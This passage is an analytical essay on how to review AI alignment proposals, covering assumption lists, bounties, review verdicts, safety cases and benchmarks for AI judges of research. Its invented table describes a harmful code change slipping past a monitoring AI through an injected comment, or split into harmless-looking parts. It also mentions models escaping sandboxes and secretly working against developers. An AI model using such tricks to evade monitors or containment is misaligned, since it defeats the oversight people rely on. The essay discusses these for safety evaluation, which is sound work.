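The easiest rule to follow is to ask for a first page that states the key problem and the key idea in plain words, which might take a builder an afternoon to write. A critic can then tell in a few minutes whether the proposal deals with the central difficulty, and use that to choose what to read. Yudkowsky wanted something like this from the essay on handing safety research over to AI, and a short version of that plan drew specific objections at once.

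The rule disadvantages builders whose ideas are hard to summarise, because critics will sometimes refute the summary but not the proposal itself. An organiser can reduce this problem by letting the builder reply with the passage of the full text that deals with the counterexample. The builder would then have to correct the summary so that the next critic doesn't make the same mistake.

A dishonest builder can put an attractive first page in front of a scheme that doesn't match it, and AI has made attractive pages very easy to produce. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), a test of how well AI models judge safety research, used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to write 80 draft research proposals for each of 67 questions, more than 5,000 in all, before several rounds of filtering and polishing. A tidy first page used to be weak evidence that somebody had spent some time thinking about the problem,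 and now it is hardly evidence of that at all.

Organisers can also ask for a numbered list of assumptions. With the list, the breaker knows what to attack, and the builder cannot add an assumption after seeing the counterexample. The list is more informative if it includes Demski's safety margin, which is the number of assumptions that can fail without the plan failing. In his example, three arguments each rely on a different pair of three assumptions. If each assumption independently has a 95% chance of being true, at least one argument holds with a probability of about 99.3%, compared with about 90% for a single argument. A plan with only one argument has a margin of zero, and Demski writes in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that he would love to have even that.

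Authors can inflate the margin, as he warns, and checking it takes a lot of work. With three assumptions and a margin of one, a reviewer deletes each assumption in turn and looks for an argument that still stands. With ten assumptions and a margin of six, the reviewer has to repeat this for 210 combinations of deleted assumptions. A reviewer can save time by first discarding any argument that is unconvincing on its own, then counting only those that are left.

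Builders can also shorten the list of assumptions by packing several claims into one ("the overseers are honest, competent and attentive") or by leaving out an assumption that all their arguments share. For example, three arguments that all depend on the developers keeping the AI's code secret would all fail if someone stole it.

Demanding a list of assumptions for a very new idea is unreasonable. Demski divides the game into an early stage, when plans and objections are both informal, and a late stage, when both are detailed. A sensible organiser would ask for the list when a builder claims a plan is safe, but not when the builder wants a few months' funding to work out a plan.

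### Getting somebody to look

Even a proposal with a good first page may go unread. A funder can assign reviewers by lot, so that whether a proposal gets examined no longer depends on its fame. In the invented example of a hundred clear and a hundred obscure proposals, this helped less than one might hope, because reviewers still miss many flaws in the obscure ones.

For *TASTE*, ten researchers rated 135 proposals, with four rating each one. They had 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, then an hour to discuss those 15 in pairs. This took about 90 hours of work in total, but each researcher had only six minutes to read each proposal, which is enough to form a preference and rarely enough to find a counterexample. If all 135 had been formal schemes that take 60 hours to review, reading each one once would have taken 8,100 hours. A funder could more realistically pick one proposal in ten at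 random for a full review, which would take about 840 hours, so that every builder runs some risk of getting one.

Reviewers chosen by lot may not know the subject. Baig and colleagues had this problem with some of their raters and recommend that later studies organise the work around researchers' narrower areas of expertise. The lot should therefore draw only from people who can follow the proposal, and for a new mathematical scheme there may be very few of them. Builders can also game the rule by submitting many machine-written entries in the hope that one gets a lenient reader, so the organiser probably needs to limit entries per person.

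Bounties can pay critics more for refuting proposals that are harder to analyze. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reports paying experienced safety researchers $150 an hour. If critics want that rate, the bounty has to be $900 for a proposal that takes 3 hours to review and that they have an even chance of refuting (150 × 3 ÷ 0.5). For a formal scheme that takes 60 hours and that they have a one in four chance of refuting, it has to be $36,000. If builders had to put up the money themselves, obscure proposals would become expensive, but so would original ones, and an outsider with a difficult idea couldn't afford to enter. A funder could instead hold back part of each grant as the bounty.

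A prize of $1,000 for breaking the formal scheme works out at about $4 an hour, so the fact that nobody has claimed it is good advertising but almost no evidence that the scheme is sound. A builder can also plant a small flaw, have a friend collect the prize for finding it, then repair it and claim to have survived scrutiny. Honest critics may prefer small flaws too if every flaw pays the same. Demski wants breakers to look for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible, so an organiser might pay several times as much for these.

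### Four verdicts

The word "unbroken" covers a proposal that ten people have attacked for a month and one that nobody has opened. Reviewers could replace it with a choice of four verdicts:

- **Broken:** critics accept a counterexample to a stated version.
- **Unbroken after N hours:** named critics spent N hours on a stated version and found no counterexample.
- **Not reviewed:** nobody has made a serious attempt.
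- **Too unclear to review:** a critic tried, and lists the questions that the builder would have to answer first.

Here is how the records might look for two proposals. The hours and results are invented.

| Entry | Clear proposal | Vague proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A second AI reads every change that an AI makes to a company's software, and a person reads whatever the second AI flags | Train the AI to be honest |
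| Assumptions | The second AI recognises harmful changes; the person can confirm them | None listed |
| Standard | A critic has to get a harmful change through in a test | Any plausible failure story |
| First version | Broken after 4 hours: a comment in the code told the second AI to ignore the change | Too unclear to review, after 1 hour: who judges the answers, what does the AI train on, what happens when judges disagree, and what will the AI do in use? |
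| Next version | The second AI no longer sees comments: unbroken after 38 hours, three critics | A critic's own reading, with crowd workers as judges: broken after 3 hours, because they reward confident mistakes |
| What critics tried | Splitting a harmful change into harmless-looking parts; misleading names in the code | Nothing further |
| Not reviewed | Whether an AI more capable than the critics could get a change through | The 54 readings with other judges |

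A critic broke the clear proposal in an afternoon, but its record is more useful than the vague proposal's. Anyone who wants to rely on the second version can see what to worry about, and anyone who wants to attack it can skip what the three critics have already tried. The builder of the vague proposal has four questions to answer and can't call the idea unbroken until they are answered.

A reader who compares proposals only by the hours critics have spent on them will overrate tangled ones, because their flaws take longer to find. Suppose a critic has a 5% chance of finding the flaw in each hour of work on a clear proposal. After 38 hours, the chance of having found it is 1 − 0.95³⁸, or about 86%. If the hourly chance is only 0.5% for a tangled proposal, the chance after 38 hours is about 17%, and it would take about 390 hours to reach 86%.

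Nobody knows these hourly chances of finding a flaw, but organisers could estimate the detection rate with an old method from software testing. They plant, say, ten known flaws in copies of a proposal and count how many the reviewers find. Reviewers who find only three probably miss most natural flaws of the same kind. The method requires someone who understands the proposal well enough to plant a convincing flaw. If nobody can, the organisers have learned that the proposal is too poorly understood to test this way.

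Builders could inflate the logged hours by recruiting friends, and critics could pad them if the work is paid. Publishing critics' names and the attacks they tried makes both harder, though it adds to the critics' work. A lazy reviewer can also call everything unclear, so the organiser should accept that verdict only when it comes with the list of questions. Training stories, a format for writing out a proposal's goal and rationale, would supply such a list.

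### Safety cases

These rules mostly depend on builders who want their proposals reviewed. A regulator or a company's board can go further and block a project until its developers have written something that critics can attack. Engineers call such a document a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where a failure can kill people.

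According to *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), developers start work on a safety case long before deployment. They first draw a boundary between the system, roughly the parts they control, and its environment, and state the conditions in which people will use the system. Then they assess how likely and severe each risk is, reduce the risks, gather evidence, and keep the argument up to date until they retire the system. Drawing the boundary too small leaves out risks that nobody will then address, while drawing it too large makes the developers responsible for things they can't control.

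Long, a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, doubts that anyone knows how to do this for very capable AI, because each step runs into unsolved scientific questions about how such systems work. For example, a developer who draws the boundary around the sandbox, the closed-off environment in which an AI trains, may write a sound argument about everything inside it and never consider that the AI might get out. But a critic can at least see where the boundary is and object to it.

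Safety cases can hide faults as well as expose them. In September 2006, a fire destroyed a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who produced it had largely assumed that an aircraft with about thirty years of service must be safe, so the work became a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave also criticised the length and obscure language of safety cases in general, and wanted them to be succinct and easy to understand. The requirement to write a safety case had produced a large document that a busy reader could not easily test.

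AI developers have only recently begun to adopt the idea. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most capable models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge at each level and make it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. The immediate requirement it proposed was therefore documentation, which is easier to produce than an argument that would stand up to a hostile reader.

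Some of OpenAI's guidelines would help a hostile reader inside the company. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers should review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run. Managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The guidelines also call for dissents, or "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that the project has failed and explain why, so somebody has the job of looking for flaws before the run starts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the models.

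*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary published soon afterwards, welcomed the list and wanted even more people to have a veto. But its writer doubted that following every item would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, and worried about the habit of listing risks one by one. A list that looks complete can reassure people about a danger that nobody thought to include, as the Nimrod's did.

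According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and from internal to public use. Two days earlier it had signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's promise to publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess, which amounts to a public list of "not reviewed" verdicts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge.

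If a developer must stop whenever reviewers are unconvinced, obscurity no longer protects a proposal, because a proposal too unclear to review stops the developer just as a refuted one does. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects this rule to fail in practice. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so the documents will be complicated and the verdicts will rest on unprincipled judgement. Auditors could then favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Under heavy pressure to continue, they may also approve documents they can't follow, and a dangerous project would go ahead with official approval.

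As a stopgap, Westover prefers rules that don't require anyone to judge an argument, such as a ban on using AI models for AI research until they are six months old. Nobody can get around a waiting period by writing an obscure document. But the rule delays safe models as long as dangerous ones, even when the developer has an excellent safety case.

### When a test can decide

Automated reviewers would make many of these rules easier to apply, and they already work well where a proposal has a measurable result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten well-known failures to reduce, such as deception, flattery and being tricked into helping with something harmful. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them on small language models and sharing the results.

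Three to five benchmarks determined the score for each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a method raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8, it closed half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which gives a low score to a method that works on only some of them. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.08 have an ordinary average of 0.36 but a geometric mean of 0.27, and a single share of zero makes the geometric mean zero. An evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

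The top method for each of the ten failures also improved on the untrained model in a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each and supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and an agent cost about $4 an hour. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and luck will have inflated the agents' figure, which is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

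Before training, each agent also had to write a short paper explaining the method, its motivation, the data and the training settings. The system froze the paper before any results came in, so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale afterwards. Another AI compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially, or if the paper omitted a detail needed to reproduce the run. Any change to the code required a new approval. Unclear papers were therefore rejected automatically, and meeting the requirement took the agents so little effort that nobody had to worry about discouraging them.

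The papers had to say what a method did, but they didn't have to prove why it would work, because the benchmarks tested whether it did. An agent could win with a messy method as long as it described the method accurately. These rules are only as good as the benchmarks, and when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the result didn't generalise.

### When people can only argue

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which people can check by experiment, from conceptual research, which they can check mainly by arguing about it. Research on flattery in a small language model is empirical, while most of the dispute over eliciting latent knowledge is conceptual. Proposals for AI more capable than any that exists need at least some conceptual work, and the review rules for that work need someone to judge the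 arguments.

*TASTE* measures how well AI models could do this job. It starts from 93 proposals that researchers wrote for an Anthropic fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that could have prompted them and wrote new proposals in answer. Ten human raters, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

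In the benchmark, an AI model has to pick which of two proposals a rater preferred. The benchmark keeps only pairs that the same rater scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs; without that limit, one proposal would have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. These rules leave 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

To estimate human accuracy, the builders compared each rater's preferences with scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with that rater, and the two agreed 77% of the time. AI models scored between about 41% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored narrowly above chance at its highest effort setting and 48% at its lowest.

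Some of the models' mistakes would be easy to exploit. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A builder could get a better rating from such a judge by repeating the funder's wording. When given examples of past ratings, models often used simple rules, such as checking for techniques that a particular researcher liked.

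The human figure overstates how often researchers agree, because it covers only the clearest cases. Before discussion and filtering, researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement with the other pair of raters across all preferences was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly higher, at 68%, only for preferences that raters held with strong confidence after discussion. This agreement doesn't show that the preferences were correct, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were good.

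An AI model sorted the recorded discussions by the cause of the disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both researchers found the text confusing. Together these were as common as disagreements about how a technique would turn out in practice (23%). Even these short, polished proposals were misread or found confusing, so a rule that asks for clear writing could prevent some disagreements.

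These results bear on an old dispute about whether judging a proposal is easier than writing one. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that it generally is, and that people might therefore safely let AI do much of the research. Others, including the alignment researcher John Wentworth, answer that people who don't understand a problem can't tell a good solution from one that merely looks good. Yudkowsky raises the same objection when he asks how to get good answers that nobody can check.

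*TASTE* gives the sceptics some support, at least for quick judgements of research plans, but it didn't test plan writing, so it can't show whether writing a plan is harder than judging one. Judging was easy in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment because people had already built the benchmarks. The three researchers chose measurable failures partly because they accept other researchers' argument that automated work is dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, where people's flawed judgement lets errors through.

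Adversarial review makes the judge's task somewhat easier, because the judge only has to check whether a counterexample works. A critic may need weeks to find a counterexample that others can often check in minutes. For example, the counterexample in which a careful robber tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond fits in a paragraph, and readers who could never have designed the training method can follow it. An AI that is bad at ranking proposals might therefore still be useful for finding counterexamples, since people only need to check the ones it finds. OpenAI already uses its strongest models this way to test containment, by having teams of them continually try to escape its sandboxes.

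At $4 an hour, 60 hours of automated attack on a formal scheme would cost $240, compared with $9,000 for a person. But if the AI finds nothing, the judge has no counterexample to check. The record then needs to show who or which model did the search, because a thousand hours from a model that overlooks a certain kind of flaw may be worth less than ten from a person who doesn't.

### Do the rules favour tidy schemes?

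One objection to these rules is that a successful alignment scheme may be untidy, with many overlapping safeguards that each work most of the time for reasons nobody fully understands. Large neural networks would have done badly under the rules, because nobody could have listed the assumptions under which training one on text would produce a useful assistant. Builders who need a good record would drop untidy schemes and write elegant ones that fail. Turner's complaint about contorted solutions is a version of this worry, although he had in mind complicated schemes that builders design to escape counterexamples.

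Neural networks succeeded without a theory because people could try them, measure the results and try again. When a proposal can be tested this way, organisers can accept measurements in place of a clear explanation, as the automated researchers' evaluator did. A proposal whose first real test is on an AI that could deceive its testers can't be tested this way, so accepting an untidy one would mean trusting it without being able to check it.

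Funding can be decided separately from the verdict. A proposal judged "too unclear to review" could get a small grant for a rewrite, or for somebody else to work out what the builder means. In the invented example, 10 of the 19 unbroken clear proposals are sound, and so are 10 of the 82 unbroken obscure ones. A funder who gives ten grants to unbroken clear proposals can expect about 5.3 of them to be sound. Giving two of those grants to unbroken obscure proposals instead lowers the expected number to about 4.5. That is worth doing only if a sound obscure proposal is at least 4.3 times as valuable as a sound clear one, which could be true if the clear ones all address the easy part of the problem.
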